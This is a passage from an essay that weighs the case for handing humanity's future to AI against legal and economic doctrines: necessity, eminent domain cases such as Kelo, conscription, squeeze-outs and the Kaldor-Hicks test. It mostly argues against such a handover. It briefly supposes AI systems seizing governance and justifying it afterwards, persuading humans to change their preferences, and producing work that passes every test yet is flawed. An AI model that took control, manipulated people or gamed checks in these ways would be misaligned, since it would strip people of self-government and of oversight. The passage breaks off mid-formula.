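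Feinberg argues that these judgments make sense together only if the owner's right survived the storm. If the emergency had cancelled the right, the hiker might owe thanks or sympathy, but not compensation. Feinberg borrows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which is doing what it forbids, and violating it, which is doing so wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's right without violating it.

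American courts have reached similar results. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm struck. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the crew had acted prudently but that the ship's owner had to pay for the damage. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family tied their boat to a private dock during a storm. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that the dock owner could be liable. So during a storm, a dock owner has liability-rule protection instead of property-rule protection. The dock owner may not refuse the boat, but can charge the boat's owner for the damage.

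These cases are the best precedent for successionists, because the law approves of overriding an owner's refusal but requires payment for any harm. Feinberg extends the idea to killing. In an example he takes from Thomson, an attacker ties an innocent child to the front of a tank and drives it at someone who can survive only by blowing up the tank. Feinberg thinks that self-defence presumably justifies doing so, but that the survivor has infringed the child's right to life and has a strong obligation to make amends to her parents.

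In all these cases, however, somebody was about to suffer a serious loss. Suppose instead that the hiker arrives on a sunny day and sees through the window an old manuscript that he could sell for $10 million. He would pay the owner twice what the owner thinks it is worth. He still may not break in, because a large gain does not count as a necessity, even when it is 20,000 times the damage to the dock in Duluth.

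Utilitarians may reject this distinction, since to them missing a benefit is as bad as suffering an equal loss. But they still need to identify someone in the same position as the person freezing outside the cabin. The digital minds that make up most of the successionists' gain do not exist yet, and never will if succession doesn't happen, so none of them is in danger while the owner decides. The comparison works only if failing to create a happy being is as serious as letting an existing one die, and most people don't believe that.

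People who favour a handover because they fear extinction have a much better claim to necessity. The AI company employee who told Teslo that he saw no other option for humanity made this kind of argument. If AI control were the only way to keep everyone from dying, a person who refused it for the whole world would resemble the dock owner who turned the family's boat loose.

But necessity is a weak defence for someone who caused the emergency or had another way out. If superintelligence is the emergency, the companies building it are causing it. Each may say that it cannot stop the others, and that may be true, but governments could stop all of them. The dissenter's position also differs from that of the dock owner, who was safe on shore and risked only minor damage to the dock. A dissenter is in the same danger as everyone else, and may sincerely judge that the proposed remedy is more dangerous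 than going without it.

It also matters that the cabin's owner gets the cabin back in spring and that the hiker can replace the window. A handover that humans could reverse once the danger had passed would be fairly close to this case. A permanent handover would be more like the hiker keeping the cabin after the blizzard.

### Whether dissenters would owe anything

If dissenters stop AI succession, successionists lose something they badly want, and they could themselves ask for compensation. Calabresi and Melamed noticed that the usual law of pollution lacked this kind of arrangement, in which courts could let a factory's neighbours stop its smoke but make them compensate the factory. They suggest this would be fair if the neighbours were rich, the factory employed poor workers, and it had been burning cheap coal before anyone built the houses. These conditions don't help the successionists'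 case, because humans were here first, and the people paying would include some of the world's poorest, while the recipients would include the owners of AI companies.

Nozick reaches a similar idea by thinking about risk. A driver with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If others forbid him to drive, they become safer and he has to pay for taxis, so Nozick thinks they should compensate him. His principle of compensation holds that people who forbid an action that only might harm others must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages.

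Nozick limits this principle tightly. Nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on them, and people who live near a factory owe its owner nothing for forbidding a dangerous process if he has other ways to make money. Nozick counts someone as disadvantaged only if a ban leaves him worse off than people normally are, not just worse off than he would have been without it. The driver is owed compensation because he loses something that almost everyone else has, whereas the factory owner loses only his most profitable option.

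On this principle, dissenters who block AI succession itself would owe successionists no compensation. Overriding the dissenters would certainly cross their boundaries, rather than merely risk doing so, so stopping it is closer to stopping the man with the revolver. Successionists would also find it hard to show a disadvantage, since a world that humans still run is the normal situation. They would lose the 1,000 they had hoped to gain, but anyone prevented from taking another person's property also loses a hoped-for gain.

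A ban on building superhuman AI is a harder case. It would prohibit something that might or might not lead to succession, which is the kind of ban Nozick had in mind. Most AI researchers could find other well-paid work, so they would have no claim to compensation. The most sympathetic loser would be someone dying of a disease that such an AI might have cured. Nozick's principle does not quite cover that person, because it applies only to people whom the ban stops from acting. Supporters of a ban might still reasonably feel that they owed the sick something, such as more money for ordinary medical research.

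Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis that Thomson supervised, argues that Nozick's whole approach to risk is "radically mistaken". Nozick treats each risky act as a separate matter between the person who imposes the risk and the person who bears it. Rabinowitz points out that in ordinary life almost everyone does both. He thinks a society should make public rules about which risks people may impose, and choose the rule-makers by special procedures, perhaps democratic ones. This approach seems to suit AI better, because one company's decision could put everybody at risk, and a private settlement between two people could not deal with that. It is also less favorable to a lone dissenter, who could vote on the rules but not veto them.

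## Eminent domain and its conditions

Eminent domain is a set of public rules of roughly the kind Rabinowitz has in mind. The state, rather than the owner or the buyer, decides whether a forced sale goes ahead, and its own laws limit when it may force one. American law is a good version to test AI succession against, because American courts have argued about those limits for more than a century.

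The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". Judges have derived four conditions from those words and from older ideas about sovereignty. Whoever takes the property must have legal authority over it. The taking must be for a public use. The owner must receive just compensation, and must have firm assurance of it before losing possession.

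Payment is only part of what makes a taking lawful. A state that takes one person's house merely to hand it to another acts illegally even if it pays the full price. So eminent domain, the most familiar liability rule in law, does not support premise 4 of the compensation argument, which treats full payment as enough.

### Who could hold the power

In *Kohl et al. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court let the federal government take land in Cincinnati for a post office over the objections of the holders of a perpetual lease. The Court reasoned that a government needs land for forts, lighthouses and courts, and that if one obstinate owner could keep it from getting that land, the government would depend on that owner for its existence. It concluded that eminent domain belongs to every sovereign and that its only foundation is necessity. A sovereign may take property for its own public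 uses, "and not for those of another".

The Court allowed the government to override an obstinate owner because governments have to survive and do their work. That reasoning gives little support to successionists, though they might like the result. Under a handover to AI, human governments would give up most of their work, and if humankind ended, so would they. A state that used eminent domain to bring about either outcome would be using a power it holds for its own preservation to abolish itself in favour of somebody else. States do sometimes dissolve or merge, but they do it by treaty or constitutional change, not by eminent domain.

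There is also no state with jurisdiction over everyone. The United States cannot take a farm in Kenya, and it has no more right to take away a Kenyan farmer's say in humanity's future. The nearest substitute would be a treaty that every government signed. Any of nearly 200 governments could hold out, and some of those that signed would have no plausible claim to speak for their people.

Legislatures often delegate the power of eminent domain to towns, railways and pipeline companies, which can use it only as far as the legislature has authorised. The town of Johnston, Rhode Island, tried to take a site to stop its owners from building affordable housing there, and in July 2026 a federal court ruled against it. Somin (2026) explains in *Federal Court Rules Against Rhode Island Town's Use of Eminent Domain* that the town lost because the state had never authorised it to take land for that kind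 of purpose, so the court didn't need to decide whether blocking housing was a public use. An AI company is in a weaker position than Johnston, because no legislature has authorised one to take away people's say over the future, and it is doubtful that any legislature has the authority to do so.

AI systems that already governed the world might claim the power of eminent domain for themselves, taking control first and finding authority for it afterwards. American law has an uncomfortable precedent for something similar. In 1884 Congress allowed a railway company to build across the Cherokee Nation's land. The Nation objected that it was sovereign there, that only it could use eminent domain within its borders, and that the company could not gain a right to build without its consent, even by paying. In *Cherokee Nation v. Southern Kansas Railway* (1890), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected these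 arguments because it regarded the Cherokees as "wards" under the authority of the United States.

So the stronger party's own court decided that the stronger party had jurisdiction. Anyone who finds that unjust should object equally if AI successors did the same to humans they regarded as their wards.

### Whether AI successors are the public

The railway is the standard example of a private company that may receive land taken by force. It qualifies because it must carry anyone who buys a ticket. Over the twentieth century, the Supreme Court allowed takings with much looser connections to the public.

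*Berman v. Parker* (1954) concerned a poor neighbourhood in Washington, D.C., where 64.3% of the dwellings were beyond repair. Congress wanted to clear the area and lease or sell part of it to private developers. The owner of a department store in good condition objected that officials were taking from one businessman to benefit another. The Court unanimously ruled against him, saying that Congress could plan the area as a whole. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), 72 private landowners held 47% of the land in Hawaii, and the state forced landlords to sell to their tenants. The Court unanimously upheld this because breaking up an oligopoly served a public purpose.

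The hardest case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, Connecticut, had lost a naval research centre with more than 1,500 jobs, and its unemployment rate was nearly double the state's. When the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research facility next to the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood, a private non-profit working for the city drew up a plan for 90 acres of hotels, homes, shops and offices. The city hoped the plan would create more than 1,000 jobs. Most owners sold, but nine, who owned 15 properties, refused. Susette Kelo loved her view of the water, and Wilhelmina Dery had lived in her house since her birth there in 1918. Nobody claimed that any of the houses was in poor condition.

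The owners lost by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that "public use" means public purpose, which includes economic development, and that courts should mostly defer to legislatures about it. A city still may not take land simply to benefit a particular private party, or use a public purpose as a pretext for doing so. Justice Kennedy, who joined the majority, stressed that New London had followed elaborate procedures and had not known who most of the private beneficiaries would be when it made the plan. He thought some transfers might be suspicious enough for courts to presume favouritism.

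Justice O'Connor wrote in her dissent that "Petitioners are not hold-outs", since they wanted no extra money and did not oppose development in the area, but objected to the takings in principle. She accepted takings for public ownership, such as a road, and takings for private owners who must serve the public, such as a railway. She explained *Berman* and *Midkiff* as cases in which the existing use of the land was harming people and the taking ended the harm, whereas Kelo's house harmed no one. She argued that if a more profitable use were enough to justify a taking, a state could replace any motel with a luxury hotel, and the winners would usually be those with political influence. Justice Thomas went further and would have allowed a taking only if the government owned the property or the public had a legal right to use it.

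The decision was very unpopular. Forty-seven states strengthened their eminent domain laws, and twelve amended their constitutions to stop takings that benefit private parties. The project failed. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it would leave. The Institute for Justice (2024), the law firm that had represented the homeowners, said the city was still offering millions of dollars in tax incentives to attract a private developer.

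*Kelo* remains the law in federal courts, as Rogers (2026) complains in *Your Castle, Their Plans*. In March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to it from property owners in Utica, New York, according to the Institute for Justice's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Infamous Kelo Eminent Domain Decision* (2025). The owners wanted closer scrutiny when a government takes land for one specifically identified private owner, a question Brandt and Somin (2025) set out in *Brief of the Cato Institute and Professor Ilya Somin as Amici Curiae*. Reason's *The Supreme Court Has an Opportunity To Correct Its Kelo Eminent Domain* reports the owners' claim that four justices had publicly called for the Court to reconsider or overturn *Kelo*. Refusing to hear a case does not endorse the earlier ruling, so *Kelo* is a valid precedent but risky to rely on.

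If the companies that make AI received the human future, succession would look like the favouritism that worried Kennedy, because those companies are few and well known, and their shareholders could become very rich from a handover. But if succession ended humankind, the shareholders would die too, and only the AI successors could be the recipients.

Whether those successors count as the public depends on how they would use what they received. A handover that required AI systems to run courts, hospitals and power grids for everyone would resemble the railway, because the dissenter could use the hospital just as a landowner could buy a ticket. It might satisfy even O'Connor, though Thomas would want people to have a legal right to the service. But if humankind ended, no member of the present public would be left to use anything, so an AI civilisation would be a purely private recipient, however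 large and happy it was.

A successionist could try to widen the public to include digital minds, and *Midkiff* is their best support. Eight billion humans control a future that might otherwise support vastly more beings, which could look like a much larger version of Hawaii's oligopoly. But Hawaii's tenants already existed and lived on the land they wanted to buy. If millions of conscious AI systems someday live under human rule and want a say in it, they will have a similar claim, and a fair answer may be to share power with them. Most of the beings that successionists count as a gain, however, are only possible future residents, and nobody could have defended the Hawaiian law by saying that a larger population might one day exist if the landlords were gone.

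Successionists might instead use O'Connor's test and argue that human control is harmful because people could destroy themselves. If so, ending that harm would be a public purpose, but it would justify only the change needed to end the danger. It could not justify ending humankind for the sake of safety.

Another doctrine in *Kelo* would be dangerous to apply to AI succession. The owners asked the Court to require a "reasonable certainty" that the promised benefits would arrive. The majority refused, reasoning that courts are poor judges of economic forecasts and that plans cannot wait years for proof. In New London, the harm from that deference was serious for the owners but limited, because the city could try another developer and the owners could live elsewhere. If succession ended humankind and the AI systems turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to try anything else.

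### A price without a market

In American law, just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing and well-informed buyer would pay a willing and well-informed seller when neither is under pressure. This measure leaves out the owner's attachment to the property. Dery's family had owned her house for more than a century, but a court would award nothing for that because a buyer would pay nothing for it. Fair market value also leaves out the gain from assembly, since courts ignore any rise in the land's value that comes from the project itself.

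In the earlier example of 100 parcels, worth 1 each separately but 300 together, a court would award each owner 1 and the developer would keep the surplus of 200. An owner who valued their parcel at 10 would lose 9, so "just compensation" can fall far short of full compensation.

Courts have practical reasons for both omissions. They can't check how much somebody loves a house, and if they awarded owners the gain from assembly, holdouts would get what they were holding out for. But market-value compensation is too low for most of the owners the government evicts, because owners who valued their houses at less than the market price would probably have sold already.

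The same thing would happen if someone created a market in consent to AI succession. Suppose an AI company offered everyone on Earth $20,000 to agree to a handover, and 5 billion people accepted. A court could then call $20,000 the going rate and award it to the other 3 billion, who had already refused that sum.

At present there are no comparable sales to go on, because nobody may sell a vote or a licence to be killed. When something has no market, such as a church or a school, courts sometimes consider what it would cost to replace. Nothing could replace humankind, but for a handover the nearest thing to a replacement might be a large territory where humans still governed themselves, like the solar system in the compromise that Bentham's Bulldog suggests.

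Even for ordinary houses, the way compensation is measured can cost the owner a great deal. *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* (Somin, 2026) criticises a June 2026 ruling about a house that a Michigan county seized over roughly $2,200 in taxes and fees. The county had appraised the house at $194,400 but sold it at auction for about $76,000, and the buyer soon resold it for $195,000. The owner's estate received about $73,800, and the justices unanimously held that it was owed no more than the auction price minus the debt. Justice Alito cited precedent and the fear that a more generous rule would make it impractical to collect unpaid taxes. The case is about tax debts, so it does not change the usual rule for roads and railways, but it shows judges choosing a measure partly because a better one would be too expensive for the government.

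In November 2026 the justices heard a dispute over whether federal or state law determines what gas pipeline developers must pay landowners. According to Law360's *Justices Signal Support For Feds In Pipeline Payout Fight*, they seemed to favour federal law. The two laws must give different amounts, or nobody would litigate the question. If compensation for a strip of land depends on who writes the rules, compensation for losing a say in the human future would depend on it far more, and AI systems or their makers might write those rules.

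### Payment before possession

The Cherokee Nation's case also settled how certain an owner's compensation must be. Three referees had valued the railway's route at $93 a mile for the main line and $36 a mile for a branch, or $7,352.94 in all. The Nation thought $500 a mile was reasonable, about ten times as much. Congress had let either side appeal to a court, but the company could start building in the meantime once it had paid double the referees' award into court.

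The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require payment in advance, but that there must be "reasonable, certain, and adequate provision" for payment before anyone disturbs the owner's possession. The double deposit met this standard, provided the company handed over the money rather than merely offering to. The Nation would keep its title to the land until it received the court's final award, and the company would become a trespasser if it failed to pay. The Nation objected that the company might go bankrupt first, and the justices answered that absolute certainty was impossible.

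For AI succession, such a deposit would be absurdly large. Compensating American dissenters alone might take $4 quadrillion, and doubling that would bring the deposit to $8 quadrillion. Successionists expect to pay from the wealth that AI will create, but most of that wealth would arrive after the handover. Dissenters would therefore have to give up possession in return for a promise, and AI successors might not keep promises to humans.

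The deposit protected the Cherokees because a court held it and could enforce the award against the railway. After a permanent handover, AI systems would run the courts, so no one could evict them as trespassers if they failed to pay.

A reversible handover could come much closer to meeting this condition. People could keep the legal right and the practical ability to take back control until they had received everything they were owed, just as the Cherokees kept their title. In the meantime, AI systems could use the courts and power stations, as the railway company could lay track. This would not work for a succession that ended humankind, because the owners would be dead before the title passed.

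Payment also did not mean the Cherokees had agreed. They mainly objected that the United States had no right to let the railway in, and they disputed the price as a fallback. The justices allowed them a new trial on the price. In a later dispute over land, the Sioux refused the money.

### Whether a state can take people

Even if successionists met all four conditions, eminent domain would still apply only to property. Property is a broad category that includes patents and contracts, and California's highest court once held that it could include a professional football team. Under the Fifth Amendment, no one may "be deprived of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", but the compensation requirement applies only to property. A government can imprison someone after a fair trial, but it cannot buy an innocent person's liberty or life at a price set by a court.

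Conscription looks like an exception. A government can order a young man to a place where he may well be killed, pay him a wage he would never have accepted freely, and imprison him if he refuses. The United States drafted about 1.9 million men during the Vietnam War, and roughly one in a hundred of them died in it. A successionist might argue that if a state may do that, it may also override a dissenter who would be paid far more.

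The case for the draft rests on a duty to serve, not on the pay. When the US Supreme Court upheld the draft in the Selective Draft Law Cases (1918), it reasoned that a government's duty to protect its citizens comes with a duty on them to serve when it needs them. Defence protects everyone in a country, including those who stay at home, so too few people may volunteer even if nearly everyone wants the country defended. A draft lottery at least spreads the risk fairly. Many people still reject the draft, and many countries do without one. But those who accept it think a soldier who died had a duty to take the risk, not that his wages made up for his death. Conscription therefore doesn't support premise 4, because the argument for it doesn't claim that the soldier has been fully compensated.

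The reasoning behind conscription might still justify a handover without compensation if AI control were the only way to keep everyone alive. As in the defence of a country under attack, the dissenter would be among those saved, and everyone would give up the same thing. But conscripts go home after a war, so this reasoning would justify AI control only for as long as the danger lasted.

A handover meant to create happy digital minds would be more like drafting people to enrich a foreign country than drafting them to defend their own. A conscript risks death so that others can go on living, whereas a handover that ended humankind would make death certain and leave nobody to protect.

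Successionists could also learn from how states treat some people who refuse the draft. American law exempts people whose moral or religious beliefs forbid them to fight in any war. Officials judge whether the belief is sincere, often by interviewing the person and looking at how they have lived, and they make mistakes. When they believe an objector, they excuse that person from fighting, usually in return for civilian work, rather than offering more money. Dissenters from AI succession cannot be exempted in the same way unless they have somewhere to live outside it.

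### Letting the neighbours vote

Some land projects need no compulsion. The majority in *Kelo* mentioned an argument that developers can often defeat holdouts by buying plots secretly, before owners realise how much their land matters to the project. This wouldn't work for AI succession, because nobody could secretly buy out 8 billion people. But two other arrangements for dealing with holdouts give the people affected more control than eminent domain does.

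Heller and Hills (2008), in *Land Assembly Districts*, propose that neighbours should decide together whether to sell. The owners in a district elect a board to bargain with the developer, then vote on the offer. If enough vote yes, everyone must sell, and the owners divide the price according to the size of their holdings. If they vote no, the project does not go ahead. No single holdout can stop the sale, and the owners can share the gain from combining their land, which they would not get if they were paid only market value.

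With 100 equal parcels and an offer of 250, each owner would get 2.5, so anyone who valued a parcel at 1 would gain 1.5. If 23 of the owners valued their parcels at 10, as in the earlier example of a sale that ought to fail, the vote would still be 77 to 23 in favour, even though the majority would gain 115.5 in total and the minority would lose 172.5. Because the vote does not reflect how much the objectors would lose, the scheme suits neighbourhoods where the only obstacle to a sale is that too many people own small pieces.

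Bargaining could also break down, because the board and the developer can deal only with each other. Even so, this treats dissenters with more respect than having a court set a price. For a handover, it would mean a worldwide vote on terms that an elected body had negotiated, with everyone sharing the gains.

AI succession lacks majority support. Going by American polls, a vote held now would very probably fail, and under this scheme that would settle the matter. The district gives votes to the people whose land is for sale and not to the developer, which counts against letting AI systems vote, as successionists might want. If they could vote, a company able to run a billion copies of its model could soon outvote humanity. The scheme also assumes that an outvoted owner can take the money and move to another neighbourhood, but someone outvoted on AI succession would have nowhere else to live.

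Company law allows a harsher version called a squeeze-out. In many countries, a buyer who has acquired about 90% of a company's shares can force the remaining shareholders to sell. Suppose a company has 100 shares that trade at 10 each, and a buyer offers 13. If the owners of 92 shares accept, the buyer can take the other 8, whose owners can often ask a court to set a fair value if they think 13 is too low. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, that value excludes any gain from the merger, much as compensation for land excludes the gain from assembly.

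Few people see squeeze-outs as a serious injustice. Shares are interchangeable, almost everyone holds them to make money, and a shareholder who is bought out can invest the payment elsewhere. Shareholders also bought their shares under laws that already allowed squeeze-outs. Dissenters to AI succession accepted no such terms in advance, and what they would lose differs from person to person. A 90% threshold is also less protective than it sounds when applied to humanity, because the remaining 10% would be 800 million people.

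A squeeze-out could be fair in a new settlement, perhaps in space, whose founding charter said that a nine-tenths vote would hand its government to AI. The settlers would have accepted the rule before they knew which side they would be on. If outvoted settlers could also leave with enough money to live well elsewhere, they would be in much the same position as squeezed-out shareholders. The charter would bind only people who had chosen to join, and their children would also need a real chance to leave.

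## The Kaldor-Hicks test and compensation that is never paid

A state that takes land has to pay the owner, and a buyer who squeezes out minority shareholders has to pay them. Economists often judge policies by a weaker standard, the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If that standard were good enough for AI succession, successionists would only have to show that the gain is bigger than the loss, and nobody would have to arrange a deposit or trust a court to enforce it.

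The standard dates from 1939. By then, many economists had given up comparing one person's happiness with another's, because nobody knew how to measure it. They could still recommend a Pareto improvement, which leaves nobody worse off, but hardly any real reform meets that condition. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, feared that economists who recommended only such changes would have little left to say about policy.

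Nicholas Kaldor had suggested a solution a few months earlier. His example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, British tariffs on grain that raised the price of bread and enriched landowners. Suppose repeal was worth £10 million to bread buyers and cost the landlords £6 million. The buyers could have given the landlords £6 million and still been £4 million ahead, so repeal passes Kaldor's test. Paying the landlords would have made repeal a Pareto improvement, but repeal passes even if the buyers kept the money and left the landlords £6 million poorer. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor thought that whether to pay the landlords was a political question on which economists, as economists, could hardly give an opinion.

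Hicks's 1939 version was much the same. He approved of any reorganisation that would allow compensation and still show a net advantage. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) explains that the test now named after Hicks alone comes from a paper he published in 1940 and works in the opposite direction. A change passes if the losers could not afford to bribe the winners to give it up. The landlords would have offered at most £6 million to keep the Corn Laws and the bread buyers would have wanted £10 million, so repeal passes this test too. For AI succession, the two tests can give opposite answers.

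### Winning some and losing some

One objection to the test is that people who lose from a change stay worse off if nobody compensates them. Interfluidity's *Welfare economics* imagines a country that makes 50 bottles of wine and 40 bolts of cloth. After opening its borders, it has 60 bottles and 50 bolts, which is enough to make everyone better off. But the vineyard owners don't share their gains, and the skilled cloth-makers, who end up picking grapes for low wages, can afford less wine and less cloth than before.

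Hicks himself worried that economic progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with some way of paying for the damage, but he did not believe that losers should always be paid.

Kaldor left payment to politics, which also assumes that the losers will still have some political power when they ask for compensation. The British landlords did, since they still sat in both houses of Parliament. After a permanent handover, dissenters would have to ask the AI systems that governed them.

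The best defence of leaving compensation unpaid is that the same people win some decisions and lose others. Hicks argued in 1941 that if a community made every change that passed the test, almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run. Suppose each project gives every person an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. After one project, half the population is worse off. After ten, only about 5% are, and after a hundred, about one person in 11 million. Someone who does not yet know which projects will hurt them therefore has a good reason to accept a rule of making every such change, even without compensation.

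The arithmetic works only if there are many projects, different people lose each time, and the losses are small enough to recover from. Even ordinary policy may not meet the second condition, because the same poor district can get the motorway, the incinerator and the airport. AI succession fails the first and third as well. If it ended humankind, there would be no later decisions for the dissenter to gain from. A permanent handover would leave the dissenter alive, and perhaps richer every year, but humans would no longer decide which projects went ahead or whether to keep the rule.

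A successionist might answer that the dissenter has already gained a great deal from this rule. Everyone alive today benefits from railways, power looms and tractors, and nobody fully compensated the people those inventions ruined, so perhaps it is now the dissenter's turn to lose. This argument has some force against people who object to every new machine. But successionists have had the same benefits, and it is not clear why only the dissenter should lose something in return. Having benefited from many small risks is also no reason to risk everything on the next one.

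Hicks mentions a harsher defence, that the losers should have allowed for the risk, and he thought it was probably decisive for ordinary inventions. A weaver who hears about power looms can save money or learn another trade. But such precautions wouldn't protect anyone from the end of humankind, and a dissenter who sees it coming can do little except try to stop it.

### Apples and pears

A change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test, which is a problem even for people who don't mind leaving the losers unpaid. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed this in 1941. The simplest example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman and is retold by Just and colleagues, whose unnamed goods are replaced with fruit here. In state X, A has two apples and B has one pear. In state Y, A has one apple and B has two pears. Each would most like to have one of each fruit but, failing that, prefers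 two of their own fruit to one.

| | A has | B has |
|---|---|---|
| State X | 2 apples | 1 pear |
| State Y | 1 apple | 2 pears |
| State Y, if B gave A a pear | 1 apple and 1 pear | 1 pear |
| State X, if A gave B an apple | 1 apple | 1 apple and 1 pear |

Suppose that in X, A has two apples and B has one pear, and that in Y, A has one apple and B has two pears. The move from X to Y passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because B could give A a pear. A would then have one of each, which is better than two apples, and B would still have one pear, as in X. But the move back to X also passes, because A could give B an apple. B would then have one of each, which is better than two pears, and A would still have one apple, as in Y. A government that followed the test could therefore go back and forth forever.

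Scitovsky's remedy was to require that a change pass the test and that its reversal fail it. Neither X nor Y beats the other under this stricter rule, which seems right. But the rule can still produce a cycle when there are three or more options, as Interfluidity points out. One project may beat the status quo, a second may beat the first, and the status quo may beat the second. AI succession has at least three options, since people could stay in charge, hand over control, let humankind end, or divide up space with the AIs.

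Just and colleagues think economists worry too much about reversals. They show that a reversal can happen only under unusual conditions. Either people must want less of something as they get richer, or the change must let a society make more of some things but less of others. A better tractor meets neither condition, because a society that has one can grow everything it grew before and more. They also show that the reversals in Coleman's example disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers.

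That is a good defence of using the test for tractors, but AI succession is the other sort of change. It might bring far more computing power and digital minds, but a handover would reduce human self-government, and the end of humankind would eliminate it. To adapt the fruit example, suppose that conscious AI systems own one data centre, humans govern two continents, and both would prefer to have some of each. A handover would leave humans with one continent and give the AIs a second data centre. The AIs could then give humans a data centre and leave them happier than they were at the start. But humans could instead refuse the handover and give the AIs a continent to govern, which would please the AIs more than the handover would have. Kaldor's test therefore favours the handover before it happens and its reversal afterwards, but if the handover is permanent, only the first result will have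 any effect.

Changes in wealth make the problem worse. Interfluidity describes a wine-grower who would drink bourbon if he were rich and a distiller who would drink wine if he were rich, so whether it is efficient to turn cornfields into vineyards depends on which of them is rich. Similarly, the most valuable uses of land and electricity are now the ones humans will pay for, because humans own nearly everything. A handover could transfer that wealth to AI systems, making their uses the most valuable and changing the prices used to judge the handover.

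A handover could also change what people want. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, warns that advanced AI systems may be able to alter human preferences through persuasion, and that economists would then be measuring welfare with preferences the AIs had shaped. Suppose today's dissenters would not accept a handover for any sum, but their grandchildren, who grew up with AI judges, would not pay a dollar to reverse it. The handover would fail the Kaldor-Hicks test under the dissenters' preferences but pass under their grandchildren's. Some of the change might come from learning that the AI judges are fair. But the grandchildren might be just as content if the AIs had only persuaded them of it, so their contentment would not show which had happened.

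### What a dissenter would pay and what they would accept

Before adding up gains and losses, someone has to value the dissenter's loss in money. The value could be the most they would pay to stop AI succession, or the least they would accept to allow it. For small losses, the two amounts are usually close. Someone who would pay $3 to avoid losing an umbrella would probably take $4 for it. For large losses, they can be very far apart, because wealth limits what people can pay but not what they would accept.

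Kaldor's test and Hicks's test of 1940 can give opposite results for the same handover. Suppose a nurse objects to a permanent handover. She might raise $500,000 to prevent it by selling everything and borrowing against her future wages, but she would want $50 million to agree to it. Suppose also that the handover is worth $10 million to successionists for every dissenter like her. It fails Kaldor's test because $10 million would not cover the $50 million she would accept. It passes Hicks's test because the $500,000 she could offer as a bribe would not persuade successionists to give up a $10 million gain.

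The world's households together own something like $500 trillion. If AI succession were worth $1 quadrillion to those who gained from it, it would pass Hicks's test even if everyone else offered everything they owned to prevent it. But it would fail Kaldor's test if even one person would refuse any sum in compensation, as some people would if they stood to lose their lives.

Economists have practical reasons to prefer asking what people would pay. Anyone can tell a pollster that they want a billion dollars, but an offer to pay has to come out of a budget, so a holdout would find it harder to exaggerate. However, this measure gives more weight to people with more money. A billionaire who mildly dislikes the handover and would give $10 million to stop it counts for 20 times as much as the nurse, who would give everything she has. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency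 and Bias* argues that critics who call efficiency tests biased towards the rich ignore where the money for public projects comes from. That seems a fair reply about a new bus line, because poor people who have to help pay for it may prefer to keep their money. It doesn't help here, because the nurse would be paying to keep something she already has, not to get a new service.

The choice between the two figures usually depends on who holds the right. If the nurse owned a house that the council wanted to take, the relevant figure would be the price she would accept for it, not the amount she could pay to keep it. Humans now control their own future, which suggests using the sum she would accept. A successionist could answer that no one has a right to keep the future human, so those who object should have to pay the others not to go ahead. That may be arguable, but the successionist would have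 to establish it before doing the calculation. The result cannot show that the nurse has no right to refuse, because the calculation already assumes whether she has one.

### Whether future AIs are winners

It is hard to say whether the future digital minds that account for most of the successionists' gain are winners in Kaldor's sense. The bread buyers of 1846 were better off after repeal than they would have been without it, but a digital mind created after AI succession would not have been worse off without succession, because it would not have existed. It also cannot agree to the deal now or put any money into it.

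If only those who already exist count, the winners would be living successionists, shareholders in AI companies, and any AI systems that are already conscious. Suppose 100 million people favoured a handover and each stood to gain $1 million. Their gains would total $100 trillion, only a fortieth of the $4 quadrillion that it might take to compensate American dissenters alone.

A successionist can reply that this is too strict. Parents reasonably care, before conceiving a child, how its life will go, and most people think it would be wrong to leave a ruined planet to people who have not been born. Future AIs could also pay compensation, in a sense, by handing over some of what they produced. But caring how a future life goes if it happens is different from having a reason to make it happen. People who want to leave a habitable planet are thinking of generations they expect to exist anyway.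 They need not believe that a couple who decide against having children make anyone worse off.

If possible minds count, their welfare cannot be measured by what they would pay, because they have no money. Someone would have to estimate how good their lives would be and weigh that directly against the dissenter's loss. Kaldor designed his test to avoid comparing one being's happiness with another's in this way. A utilitarian will gladly make the comparison, but should not then cite Kaldor's test in support of the result. It would be even less fair to measure the AIs' gain by their happiness and the nurse's loss by her savings.

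In Perrier's model of economies with superintelligent AI, institutions give each agent a weight between 0 and 1, and only agents with a weight above 0 count in Pareto comparisons. A change that hurts AI systems can therefore be a Pareto improvement only if their weight is 0, in which case they are like tractors and switching one off harms nobody. Perrier also notes that AI systems may create new agents, so who counts is not fixed before the decision. This gives AI succession an advantage once it has happened, because existing AIs could lose a great deal if humans took charge again, while AIs that were never created lose nothing if humans stay in charge.

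### One number that decides the result

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) show how much can depend on such a weight. They consider an economy in which AI agents do far more work than people can check. Some of the unchecked work looks fine at the time but is not what anyone wanted, like software that passes every test but has a serious flaw. This work still uses up real resources that people could otherwise consume.

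Whether that is a disaster depends, in their model, on a number they call λ (lambda), which runs from 0 to 1. Leaving out a discount for later years, total welfare in any year is

U(human consumption) + λ × V(AI consumption)

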